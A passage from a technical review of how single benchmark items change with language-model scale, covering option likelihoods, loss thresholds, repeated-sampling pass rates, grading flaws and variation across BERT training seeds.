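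High correlations on log-likelihood have the opposite weakness, since they show steady ordering but reveal little about slope. An item whose probability goes 0.010, 0.011, 0.012, 0.013, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 across seven models has a Spearman correlation of 1, as does an item that rises from 0.10 to 0.16 in steps of 0.01. Pearson's correlation would not reliably separate them either, as a pure step after the fourth of seven evenly spaced models scores 0.87. The ARC-Challenge result does rule out the possibility that the likelihood of the right option often falls or wanders as compute grows. Determining whether that likelihood rises abruptly or gradually would require fitting a curve to each item's values.

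### How the wrong options decide the mark

Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the effect of wrong options with a four-option item whose right option has a probability of 0.4. The item scores 1 if the model spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over the three wrong options, but 0 if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. The first two rows below show their example, and the other two add cases in which some of the probability goes to text outside the listed options.

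| Right option | Wrong options | Other text | Choice-normalised probability | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.60, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0 |

The right option has the same likelihood in all four rows, so a curve of that likelihood would show no difference between them. The right option's choice-normalised probability only partly determines whether the item is marked correct. Above 0.5, the right option must be ahead, and below 0.25, at least one of the three wrong options must beat it. Between those values, the mark depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. An item with two options has no such middle range, since whichever option has more than half is the model's answer.

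These shifts need not average out over a whole benchmark, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. Suppose 100 items look like the first row of the table and another 100 look like the second, with the tempting wrong option equally often in each position. Both sets have an average probability of 0.4 on the right option and 0.2 on each wrong position, but the model scores 100% on the first set and 0% on the second. Someone forecasting accuracy from the average probability of wrong options therefore couldn't distinguish the two sets.

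Shifts that average to zero can also change the score. Suppose the right option leads by 0.1 in log-likelihood on each of 100 items. If the strongest rival then gains 0.3 on half of the items and loses 0.3 on the other half, the average lead is unchanged but accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The items on which the rival lost ground were already right, so they cannot offset the new errors. If half of the items had started 0.1 behind instead, and the shifts were spread evenly over both groups, as many items would have become right as wrong. Such shifts therefore change accuracy most when many items start on the same side of the line between right and wrong.

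On many benchmarks, the average is still regular enough to forecast. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves directly to benchmark accuracy for training runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The curves predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error below three percentage points. However, the fits left out runs that scored less than five points above chance, so they give little indication of when accuracy on a benchmark will rise above chance. A good forecast of the average also doesn't identify which items will flip.

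### Do wrong options follow their own trends?

Forecasting a model's score on a single item requires a trend for the probability of the correct option and one for each wrong option the model might plausibly choose. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which made them hopeful that such trends exist. But at any given probability of the correct option, the probability on wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude. They left open whether anyone could fit a reliable curve to each wrong option of each item, and they did not try to predict a large model's scores from those of smaller models.

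Even smooth trends would give poor forecasts if the right option and its rival improve at similar rates. Suppose that an item's right option trails its strongest rival by 0.4 in log-likelihood. For each tenfold increase in compute, the right option gains 0.8 and the rival 0.6, so the right option should overtake the rival after a hundredfold increase. If the rival actually gains 0.5, this happens after a 22-fold increase, and if it gains 0.7, after a 10,000-fold increase. Errors of 0.1 in either direction in the rival's slope thus spread the predicted crossing over more than two orders of magnitude of compute, even though both likelihoods change smoothly.

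In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) measured the perplexity of right and wrong answer options for six models in Meta's OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it falls as a model assigns a text higher probability. On 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, the perplexity of both right and wrong options fell with model size. The researchers had expected larger models to assign wrong options lower probability, since most of these are false. Perplexity fell even for strings of random tokens, which they attribute to larger models being better at following whatever pattern the context sets.

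Accuracy still improved because a gap in likelihood opened between right and wrong options. Suppose that, from a smaller model to a larger one, the perplexity of a right option falls from 10 to 5 and that of a wrong option falls from 12 to 6. Both options become twice as likely per token, but the gap in log-likelihood per token stays at 0.18, so the larger model is no better at telling them apart. If the wrong option's perplexity falls only to 9, the gap grows to 0.59. The larger model then favors the right option by a much wider margin, even though it also assigns the wrong option a higher probability than the smaller model did.

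On some items, the correct response becomes more likely with scale, but its lead over an incorrect response shrinks. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models can ignore distracting instructions, and compared the perplexity of the correct response with that of a response that follows the distraction. Between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, the median perplexity fell from 3.90 to 3.53 for the correct response and from 8.28 to 6.06 for the distracted one. The gap between the medians in log-likelihood per token therefore shrank from 0.75 to 0.54. A curve of the correct response alone would show improvement on these items but miss the narrowing gap.

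The set of options also affects the curve. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested three models on questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and increased the number of candidate answers from 5 to 160. The probability of the right candidate fell substantially, while that of the strongest wrong one rose. With 160 candidates, two of the three models gave a wrong candidate a higher log-likelihood per token than the right one, on average. These changes occurred with each model's scale fixed, so an item's choice-normalised curve applies only to a particular list of options. Adding a tempting wrong answer can move the point at which the item flips.

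Likelihoods are also harder to compare when the options differ in length, because every extra token lowers a text's likelihood. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing an option's log-likelihood by its length, and *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) measures that length in characters in its accuracy rule. Suppose a right option of 20 characters has a log-likelihood of -10 and a wrong one of 8 characters has -6. The wrong option has the higher total, but the right one has the higher value per character (-0.5 against -0.75), so whether the model solves the item depends on which of these two common rules is used.

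### Gradual tasks and breakthrough tasks

Xia and colleagues also compared 12 gradual tasks, on which accuracy rises steadily, with 6 breakthrough tasks, on which it jumps. The gradual tasks included working out dates and recognising common misconceptions, and the breakthrough tasks included matching Swahili proverbs to English ones and describing a line of code. The researchers picked the tasks using two formulas from BIG-bench and then checked the curves by eye, because the formulas alone did not sort the tasks well enough.

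They plotted accuracy and the perplexity of the answer options against the models' perplexity on held-out text, which measures how well a model predicts language. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose steeply once held-out perplexity fell below 8. In the models with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, the perplexity gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point. On the gradual tasks, accuracy rose throughout, while the average perplexities of right and wrong options fell together and separated only near the end.

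The gradual tasks show that the average gap is a poor guide to individual items. Their accuracy improved for a long stretch in which the average gap hardly moved. This can happen because an item's mark depends only on how the correct answer compares with the most likely wrong option, whereas the average gap also includes wrong options that were never likely to be chosen and items where the correct answer was already well ahead. Some items' marks can therefore change with little effect on the average.

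When Xia and colleagues followed the breakthrough tasks through training, most of the suddenness disappeared. Accuracy fluctuated widely from checkpoint to checkpoint but rose continuously overall. Selection may explain part of the contrast. All of the tasks had fewer than 1,000 examples, and anyone who looks for jumps in the scores of a few fully trained models will tend to pick tasks where chance exaggerated a jump. Dozens of checkpoints show the trend more clearly, but only for a task as a whole. Xia and colleagues also warn that their aggregated measurements might conceal patterns in individual tasks.

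### Thresholds in pre-training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* disputes the account of smooth improvement. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and plotted performance against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text. On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school maths set GSM8K), it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Performance rose above guessing at about the same loss for all three model sizes.

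As the first section noted, Du and colleagues found that the turning point also appears with continuous scores on both MMLU and C-Eval, although the Brier score had been improving before the loss reached 2.2. They argue that this early improvement was not progress on the questions. On a four-option exam with evenly distributed answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. Its score would improve to 0.75 if it always gave each option a probability of 0.25, but it still wouldn't be using the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that the model has learned something about the answers.

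They make a similar objection to Xia and colleagues. The perplexity of the right option can fall smoothly while the perplexity of the wrong options falls just as fast, in which case the model learns nothing about which option is right. The two findings are compatible because ln p = ln M + ln q, where p is the likelihood of the right option, M is the total likelihood of all the options, and q is the right option's share of that total. If M rises while q stays at a quarter, p still rises. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the 90% of ARC-Challenge items whose log-likelihood rises steadily with compute.

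The evidence for thresholds in maths is weaker. On GSM8K the models wrote out their reasoning, and the graders checked the final answer by exact match. Du and colleagues tested continuous scores only on the two exams, so a threshold in exact match on GSM8K could still hide a rise in the success rate from one in ten million to one in ten thousand.

All of these curves are benchmark averages, which limits what they can show about individual items. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so the standard error of an accuracy near 25% is about 0.4 percentage points. If a model went from guessing on 1% of the questions to always answering them correctly, its accuracy would rise by 0.75 points, or about two standard errors. A flat stretch therefore means that few items became solved on balance, but results on individual items can still change. For example, a model that always answers A and one that always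 answers B both score about 25%, but they get different marks on half of the questions.

The shared turning point suggests that many items depend on something the models acquire at about the same loss. This may be the skill of answering multiple-choice questions, but RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to difficulty, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer and MMLU does not. Still, a smooth curve can appear to have a threshold. If accuracy follows a logistic curve from 25% to 100%, it is only 26.5% after 2% of the rise, which is hard to distinguish from guessing on a plot.

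The choice of horizontal axis also affects how steep a rise looks, because loss falls more and more slowly as models grow. Under the Chinchilla law with unlimited data, halving the distance between the loss and its irreducible part takes about 7.7 times as many parameters. A drop of 0.4, from 0.8 above the irreducible loss to 0.4 above it, therefore takes the same multiple as the next drop of 0.2. Du and colleagues' models have a different vocabulary and training text, so this multiple is only a guide. Still, a rise that looks steep against loss may span a wide range of scale, and comparing a transition width measured in loss with one measured in compute requires a conversion of this kind.

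### When the item asks for a free answer

For items without listed options, the closest equivalent to the likelihood of the right option is the likelihood of a reference solution. Its absolute value is a poor guide to the chance of success. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to each token of a 100-token worked solution assigns the whole text a probability of about 0.00003, yet it may solve the problem most of the time with differently worded solutions. Changes in the likelihood could still be informative if models that assign the reference solution a higher likelihood also succeed more often.

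In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) related Pythia models' benchmark success rates under repeated sampling to the average likelihood of the reference solutions. They used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K, this relation fitted the data more closely than one based on compute. It was also much more stable. The fitted curve hardly changed when the researchers used only models with at most about 1/100,000 of the largest model's compute, whereas the compute-based curve was stable only when they included models with at least about 1/100 of that compute. However, the likelihood-based forecasts for the largest model were no better overall.

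This is encouraging evidence about whole benchmarks but weak evidence about single items, because the formula averages the probabilities themselves, and a few problems with short, predictable solutions can dominate the average. If one reference solution has a probability of 10^-10 and another 10^-30, the second contributes practically nothing. A model could become far more likely to solve the second problem without visibly changing the predictor.

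The likelihood of the correct answer also tracks success better on some kinds of item than on others. *DataDecide* (2025) used small models to predict which training data would produce the better large model. On the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, the small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be useful, but the probability they gave to the correct answer predicted which large model would be more accurate about 80% of the time. On common maths benchmarks, using this probability hardly improved predictions of the large models' accuracy. Predictions there were right more than 80% of the time only when the large models were also judged by the probability they gave to the correct answer.

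## Measuring success rates by repeated sampling

When an item accepts many different answers, the direct way to measure its success probability is to have the model answer many times and count the successes. How small a probability this can detect depends on the number of attempts. A model with a pass rate of 0.0005 on an item will almost certainly fail a single attempt, but if it makes 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

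pass@10,000 = 1 - (1 - 0.0005)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%.

A model that fails every attempt at an item may still have a non-zero pass rate. If the true pass rate is p, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So 200 failures in a row are good evidence that the pass rate is below 1.5%, and 10,000 are good evidence that it is below 0.03%. If the model solves a hard item c times, the relative error of the estimated pass rate is roughly 1/√c, so ten successes give the pass rate to within about a third.

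### Sampling until the model succeeds

A fixed number of attempts suits few items, because easy ones need a handful and hard ones need thousands. Hu and colleagues let the number vary with a procedure they call PassUntil:

1. Sample one answer and grade it immediately.
2. Repeat until r answers have passed, where r is 1 or 2.
3. Count the answers drawn, K, and estimate the pass rate as r/K.
4. Stop at a cap if the successes haven't come. The cap was 100,000 answers on most tasks and 10,000 on HumanEval.

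If r is 2 and the second success comes on the 4,000th answer, the estimate is 0.0005. In principle the method can measure any pass rate above zero, given enough computing power.

Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the pass rate that makes the observed K most probable. For a single item, however, the estimate is very rough. Suppose the true pass rate is 0.1% and r is 1. In 95% of runs, the first success comes between the 25th and the 3,700th answer, which gives estimates from 4% down to 0.027%. The estimate is also too high on average, by a factor of about seven in this example, because an early success produces a very large value. Setting r to 2 reduces the average overestimate to a factor of about two. Averaging over many items reduces the scatter but not this bias.

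The researchers trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. Each model saw about 20 tokens per parameter, so the 68-fold range in parameters corresponds to a range of about 4,600-fold in training compute. For two HumanEval items, they list the pass rates of the six smaller sizes:

| Parameters (billions) | Pass rate on item 24 | Pass rate on item 20 |
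|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.1% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 35.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 56.8% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 | 79.7% | 0.81% |

Item 24 has a gradual curve. On the ln(-ln p) scale, where the simple scaling law is a straight line, the best-fit line through its six points gives an exponent of about 0.8. On this fit, its success probability would rise from 10% to 90% between roughly 0.12 and 5.7 billion parameters, a transition width of 1.7 orders of magnitude in parameters or 3.3 in compute. But the points don't follow the line closely, because the pass rate rose sevenfold between 0.1 and 0.2 billion parameters and then hardly moved up to 0.5 billion.

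Sampling noise is too small to explain this unevenness. All the values in the table are multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that each item was sampled 1,600 times. With that many samples, the standard error of a 35% pass rate is about 1.2 percentage points. But each point comes from only one training run, so a different seed might have produced a smoother or rougher curve.

An evaluator who took one answer per model on item 20 would almost certainly have recorded six failures, even though the pass rate rose 13-fold between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. That multiple is uncertain because the lowest non-zero pass rate comes from a single success. The three pass rates of zero are also uncertain, since an item with a true pass rate of 0.1% would produce no successes in 1,600 answers about one time in five.

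### Forecasts from item curves

Hu and colleagues used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the average pass rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model in two ways. In the dataset-level fit, they averaged the pass rates over all items and fitted one curve to the averages. In the instance-level fit, they fitted a separate curve to each item, extended every curve to 2.4 billion parameters and averaged the predictions. Fitting each item separately helps when difficulty varies, because easy items level off near 100% while hard ones are still close to zero.

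| Task and model series | Measured average pass rate | Dataset-level prediction | Error | Instance-level prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code models | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | +9.3% | 0.05987 | -0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed models | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | +21.3% | 0.04402 | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixed models | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | +9.0% | 0.00352 | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed models | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | -8.7% | 0.003112 | +19.3% |

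The instance-level method was more accurate in three of the four cases, and its HumanEval prediction for the code models was almost exact. This accuracy is limited evidence about single items, because errors on individual items can cancel in the average and the 2.4-billion-parameter model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit. The separate curves did worse than the single curve on Emoji Movie, which had 41 test items and an average pass rate of about 0.25%.

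Some item curves also relied on likelihoods, because small models often solved hard items too rarely for a fit. For such items, Hu and colleagues extrapolated the loss on the reference answer to the larger model, then converted it into a pass rate using the relation between loss and pass rate on easier items. They caution that this relation is statistical, so two items with the same loss can have different pass rates.

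The scaling law could describe most of the item curves Hu and colleagues examined, although the curves began at different heights and rose at different speeds. They left the items that departed from the law for later investigation and didn't report how many there were. The method therefore provides evidence of gradual improvement on many items but can't rule out abrupt improvement on a minority.

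Hu and colleagues found evidence of accelerating growth on five of eight BIG-bench tasks in "unnatural in-context learning", where a model has to pick up an odd pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. They fitted one curve per task, to the average pass rate on 20 sampled questions, so the evidence is about whole tasks rather than single questions. On the other three tasks, the smallest one or two models had no success within 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the curve's shape.

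### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an earlier forecast that covered a much larger range of compute. The company predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, and registered the predictions before training finished. The predicted quantity was the mean log pass rate, for which one takes the logarithm of each problem's pass rate and then averages. OpenAI found approximately

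-mean(ln p) = αC^-β,

where C is training compute and α and β are positive constants.

Averaging the logarithms of pass rates gives hard problems more influence than averaging the pass rates themselves. Suppose a model has pass rates of 0.5 and 0.0005 on two problems. If the lower one rises tenfold to 0.005, the ordinary average barely changes, from 0.250 to 0.253, but the exponential of the mean log pass rate rises from 0.016 to 0.05. However, a single pass rate of zero makes the mean log pass rate undefined, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore restricted the relationship to problems that every model in the fit would solve at least once within some large number of samples.

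The GPT-4 Technical Report set aside the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and divided the rest into six difficulty buckets, based on the results of smaller models. Its prediction of GPT-4's performance on the third-easiest bucket was very accurate. The predictions for the other buckets were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

This shows that pass rates can be predictable over a thousandfold range of compute, but only when averaged within a bucket. The mean log pass rate follows the simple scaling law exactly if every problem in the bucket follows it with the same exponent. It can also follow the law if pass rates on some problems rise too fast and on others too slowly, as long as the deviations cancel. OpenAI notes that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse with scale. The selection would also exclude any problem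 that small models truly cannot solve and on which success later appears abruptly. OpenAI hypothesised that the relationship holds for all the problems, but the forecast did not test that.

### Why the average falls more slowly than any item

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how many problems a model solves at least once as the number of attempts grows. They drew 10,000 answers per problem from each of two Llama-3 models, using 128 GSM8K problems and 128 MATH problems. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model had a pass rate above 75% on 84 problems, between 25% and 75% on 29, between 10% and 25% on ten, and below 10% on five. It neither reliably solved nor reliably failed the 39 problems with pass rates between 10% and 75%, nearly a third of the set.

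On MATH, the same model solved 82.9% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. Much weaker models also improved with more attempts. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, had an average pass rate of 0.27%, but it solved 57% of the problems at least once in 10,000 attempts.

The share of unsolved problems often fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts, which is much slower than one would expect from a single problem. For an item with pass rate p, independent attempts all fail with probability

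(1 - p)^k ≈ exp(-kp)

after k attempts, where the approximation holds for small p. Each further attempt multiplies the failure probability by the same factor, so it falls exponentially. With p = 0.1, it is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after 100.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by how pass rates vary between problems. Let f(p) be the density of pass rates over the benchmark, so that f is high where many problems have similar pass rates. The average failure probability after k attempts is then

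average failure = ∫ (1 - p)^k f(p) dp.

By that point the model has almost certainly solved the problems with pass rates well above 1/k, and almost certainly not those with pass rates well below it. The average failure therefore mostly counts the problems with pass rates below about 1/k. Suppose that near zero the density has the form f(p) ≈ Cp^(b-1), with b and C positive. Writing u for kp gives

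average failure ≈ Ck^-b ∫ u^(b-1) exp(-u) du = CΓ(b)k^-b,

because the remaining integral, written Γ(b), no longer depends on k. Each problem's failure probability falls exponentially, while the average falls as the power k^-b. Once nearly all problems are solved, the average failure is also nearly equal to minus the logarithm of the average success rate, the quantity to which researchers fitted the power law.

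The exponent b is smaller when more problems have pass rates close to zero. If pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1, and ten times as many attempts cut the failures to about a tenth. If b is 0.3, the density of pass rates rises steeply near zero, and ten times as many attempts only halve the failures. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero.

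The Pythia models' answers to the 128 MATH problems were consistent with the explanation. Each problem's failure probability fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and the pass rates clustered near zero as predicted. The exponents calculated from the distributions of pass rates closely matched those fitted directly to the averages.

### What the pile-up means for unsolved items

Whether an item counts as unsolved depends on the number of attempts as well as on the item. Pythia-160M failed 43% of the MATH problems in all 10,000 attempts. If minus the logarithm of the share of problems solved at least once follows a single power law in the number of attempts, the published values for 1 and 10,000 attempts imply an exponent of about 0.26. Under that law, 100,000 attempts would raise the share solved from 57% to about 73%, so more than a third of the previously unsolved problems would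 be solved.

Extending the power law beyond 10,000 attempts is an assumption. A power law over 10,000 attempts gives evidence about pass rates down to roughly 1 in 10,000, but below that the data can't distinguish a pass rate of 1 in 10 million from zero. If the model had no chance on 5% of the problems, the average failure rate would eventually level off at 5%.

Schaeffer and colleagues account for the unsolved items without guessing their individual pass rates. After n attempts per item, they find the share of items with no success and fit a distribution of pass rates that puts the same share of its probability below 1/n. They then use it to calculate how the average would change with more attempts. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the error of a line fitted to the averages. It can forecast how many items will gain a success, but not which ones.

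Because the pile-up comes from models of fixed size, it doesn't reveal how fast any item moves out of it as models grow.

### More attempts or a larger model

More attempts raise pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, but don't change the pass rate p. A larger model changes p, by amounts that can differ between items. From 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate rose 2.2-fold on Hu and colleagues' item 24 and 13-fold on item 20. Giving the smaller model more attempts couldn't reproduce this change in the items' relative difficulty.

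Brown and colleagues plotted the share of problems solved against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, and found that models of the same family had curves of similar shape at different horizontal positions. If a larger model multiplied every small pass rate by ten, its curve would be the smaller model's curve shifted by a factor of ten toward fewer attempts. The averages fit this description reasonably well, but they don't show that individual pass rates all rise by the same factor.

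Making several attempts with a smaller model can also take less computation to obtain one success than using a larger model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model needs about a ninth as much computation per token as the 70-billion-parameter one. If their pass rates on an item were 2% and 10%, nine attempts by the smaller model would succeed at least once 17% of the time, using roughly as much computation as one attempt by the larger. Brown and colleagues found that the smaller model solved more GSM8K and MATH problems at every computation budget they compared, but the result differed on programming problems.

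Repeated sampling still requires a way to identify the correct answer among the wrong ones. On MATH, raising the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But drawing more answers does not increase the proportion that are correct. Over the same range, the best result from choosing either the most common answer or the one a separate scoring model preferred rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

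The number of attempts also changes how sharp an item's curve looks. The table below gives the increase in parameters needed to raise pass@k from 10% to 90% for two items. One follows the simple scaling law with an exponent of 0.5, and the other follows a logistic curve with a discrimination of 1.5 per factor of ten in parameters.

| Attempts k | Increase in parameters, scaling law | Increase in parameters, logistic curve |
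|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480-fold | 850-fold |
| 10 | 8.3-fold | 140-fold |
| 100 | 3.3-fold | 120-fold |
| 10,000 | 1.9-fold | 110-fold |

With 10,000 attempts, pass@k reaches 10% when the pass rate is about 0.001% and 90% when it is about 0.023%. Under the scaling law, pass rates this small grow so fast that less than a doubling in model size covers that range. Success on the same item therefore rises very gradually with size when measured on single attempts, but abruptly when measured as at least one success in 10,000. On the logistic curve, small pass rates grow more slowly, so the transition narrows only modestly. A study that reports a transition width for pass@k has to give k, and that width can't be used as the width for one attempt.

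In work on pretraining scaling laws, Schaeffer and colleagues sampled answers from Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters and fitted power laws relating average benchmark success to training compute. On GSM8K, the exponent rose from 0.12 for one attempt to 0.38 for 10,000 attempts. The fitted curve for one attempt levelled off below full success, but this ceiling disappeared at about 100 attempts. On MATH, the exponent for 10,000 attempts was 0.58, but some of the ceiling remained.

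That 2025 study has unusually fine measurements for individual items across model sizes. The researchers drew at least 16,384 answers per problem from each checkpoint, then continued until they had ten successes or 32,768 answers. This produced about 900 million answers over the two benchmarks. They estimate that the GSM8K half took at least 81,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or more than $112,000. But that calculation uses 320,000 answers per problem, about ten times their stated maximum, and correcting it gives about 8,100 hours and $11,000. They averaged the pass rates over each benchmark before fitting, so their exponents describe whole benchmarks and don't show the shapes of the curves for individual items.

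Other researchers can fit item curves from earlier data. AIMS's catalogue entry *Large Language Monkeys* lists the answers that Brown and colleagues released for 525 items, with each answer marked correct or incorrect.

### Lucky guesses, faulty checkers and temperature

With thousands of attempts, very small flaws in grading can determine the result. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, or a model guesses the right number once in a thousand attempts without solving the problem, pass@10,000 is practically 100%.

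Hu and colleagues ran into this problem on Emoji Movie, where an answer passed if the film's title appeared anywhere in it. Titles that are ordinary words, such as *It*, turned up by accident, and small and large models had similar pass rates on those items. The researchers removed nine of their 50 sampled items for this reason, and three of 50 Date Understanding items because a model could copy the answer from the question. PassUntil is also unsuited to multiple-choice items, because guessing among four options gives a pass rate of 25%, which hides much smaller improvements.

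To check for lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model reached the listed answer to a GSM8K problem. The reasoning was sound in 96 of them. For problems with pass rates of 10% or less, it was sound in 11 of 15 solutions, and three of the other four were for a single problem whose listed answer was wrong. So this model's rare successes were mostly genuine, at least on school maths. The check doesn't cover Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH. That model's average pass rate was only 0.27%, so guessing small whole numbers could account for a larger share of its successes.

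The problem whose listed answer is wrong also shows how an incorrect answer key can distort an item's curve. The 8-billion-parameter model occasionally produced the listed answer, while the 70-billion-parameter model never did in 10,000 attempts. The measured success rate on this item would therefore fall with model size, even though avoiding a wrong answer is an improvement.

Tests can accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software-repair tasks, had tests that could give different results for the same program. They also found that for 35 of 122 problems in CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. If tests reject 30% of correct programs at random, a perfect model has a pass rate of 70%, so an evaluator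 who expects the curve to reach 90% will never see the transition finish.

Temperature changes both an item's transition width (see the section on theory) and how pass rates are spread over a benchmark. Suppose an item has only two plausible answers, and the right one's log-likelihood is 2 lower than the wrong one's. The pass rate is 12% at a temperature of 1, 1.8% at 0.5, and about 0.005% at 0.2. If the right answer's log-likelihood is 2 higher instead, the pass rate rises from 88% to 98% and then to almost 100%. Lowering the temperature therefore moves pass rates towards 0% or 100%, which adds to the pile-up near zero even though the model hasn't changed. Schaeffer and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for all the Pythia models, so these models' pass rates can be compared with each other but not directly with rates that other researchers measured at lower temperatures.

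## Retraining the same model with different random seeds

Repeated sampling can measure the pass rate of one trained network precisely, but a second network of the same size, trained on the same data with a different seed, may have a different pass rate. With only one network per size, an evaluator can't separate the effect of scale from luck in training. Suppose that 30% of small networks and 50% of large ones would solve an item under greedy decoding. An evaluator who trains one of each will see the item go from failed to solved 35% of the time, go from solved to failed 15% of the time, and stay the same the other 50%. The same 20-point rise in the item's success probability can therefore appear as an improvement, a decline or no change.

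An evaluator can solve this problem by training many networks of each size and calculating the share that get each item right. Zhong and colleagues did this for BERT and called that share the item's instance accuracy.

### Fifty BERT networks of each size

The smallest model, BERT-Mini, has 4 layers, and the largest, BERT-Large, has 24. Pretraining took about 3,840 hours on eight-core TPU processors, even though the researchers shortened the training passages to save computation. They then fine-tuned each of the ten pretrained networks of each size five times per task, training it further on labelled examples. There were three tasks. In MNLI, the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, and in SST-2, whether a piece of text is positive or negative.

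Comparing single networks would have been misleading. On MNLI, one BERT-Large network did worse than one BERT-Base network, the next size down, on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two BERT-Base networks fine-tuned with different seeds disagree on 8% of items, so each beats the other on about 4%. Chance could account for most of the 4.5%.

| Model | Average MNLI accuracy | Items on which two networks disagree, different fine-tuning seed only | Items on which two networks disagree, different pretraining seed | Standard deviation of overall accuracy |
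|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 74.3% | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.2 points |
| Small | 76.7% | 7.2% | 10.7% | 0.3 points |
| Medium | 78.9% | 8.0% | 10.7% | 0.3 points |
| Base | 81.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 0.2 points |
| Large | 83.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 0.2 points |

Overall accuracy varies little between seeds because gains and losses on different items nearly cancel. If an item's instance accuracy is p, two independently trained networks disagree on it with probability 2p(1 - p). If v is the average of p(1 - p) over a test of n items, two networks disagree on a share 2v of the items on average. If the items also flip independently, the standard deviation of overall accuracy is √(v/n). With 10% disagreement and 10,000 items, the standard deviation is only 0.22 percentage points. A stable benchmark score across seeds is therefore poor evidence that results on single items are stable.

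All of this disagreement comes from the minority of items that only some networks of a given size get right. A disagreement rate of 10% would arise, for example, if 30% of items had instance accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the rest were always right or always wrong. Some of the items with intermediate accuracy are probably partway through a transition at that size. Others may stay near one half at every size, for instance because the correct label is debatable, so results from a single size can't show how many items are in transition.

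### A lower bound on the items that get worse

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know on how many items larger networks are truly worse. The obvious method is to subtract the small networks' instance accuracy from the large networks' and count the negative differences, but some of these will be due to chance. The researchers estimated how many with a random baseline:

1. Take ten small and ten large networks.
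2. For each item, subtract the share of small networks that are right from the share of large ones that are right. Call the result the observed difference.
3. Shuffle the networks into two groups, each with five small and five large ones, and subtract one group's share from the other's. The groups have the same make-up, so this baseline difference reflects only chance.
4. Choose a negative threshold t, such as -0.4. Count the share of items with an observed difference of t or lower, and subtract the share with a baseline difference of t or lower.

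On a histogram of the differences, this compares the left tails of two distributions. The result is, on average, no larger than the true share of items on which the large networks are worse. To see why, consider an item on which they are at least as good. Its observed difference compares ten networks with the higher success probability against ten with the lower one, whereas the baseline compares two equal mixtures. The observed difference is therefore no more likely than the baseline to fall below t, and the item adds zero or less to the expected result. An item on which the large networks are worse adds at most one. Adding up all the items gives

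share of items that get worse ≥ expected value of [share observed at or below t - share in the baseline at or below t].

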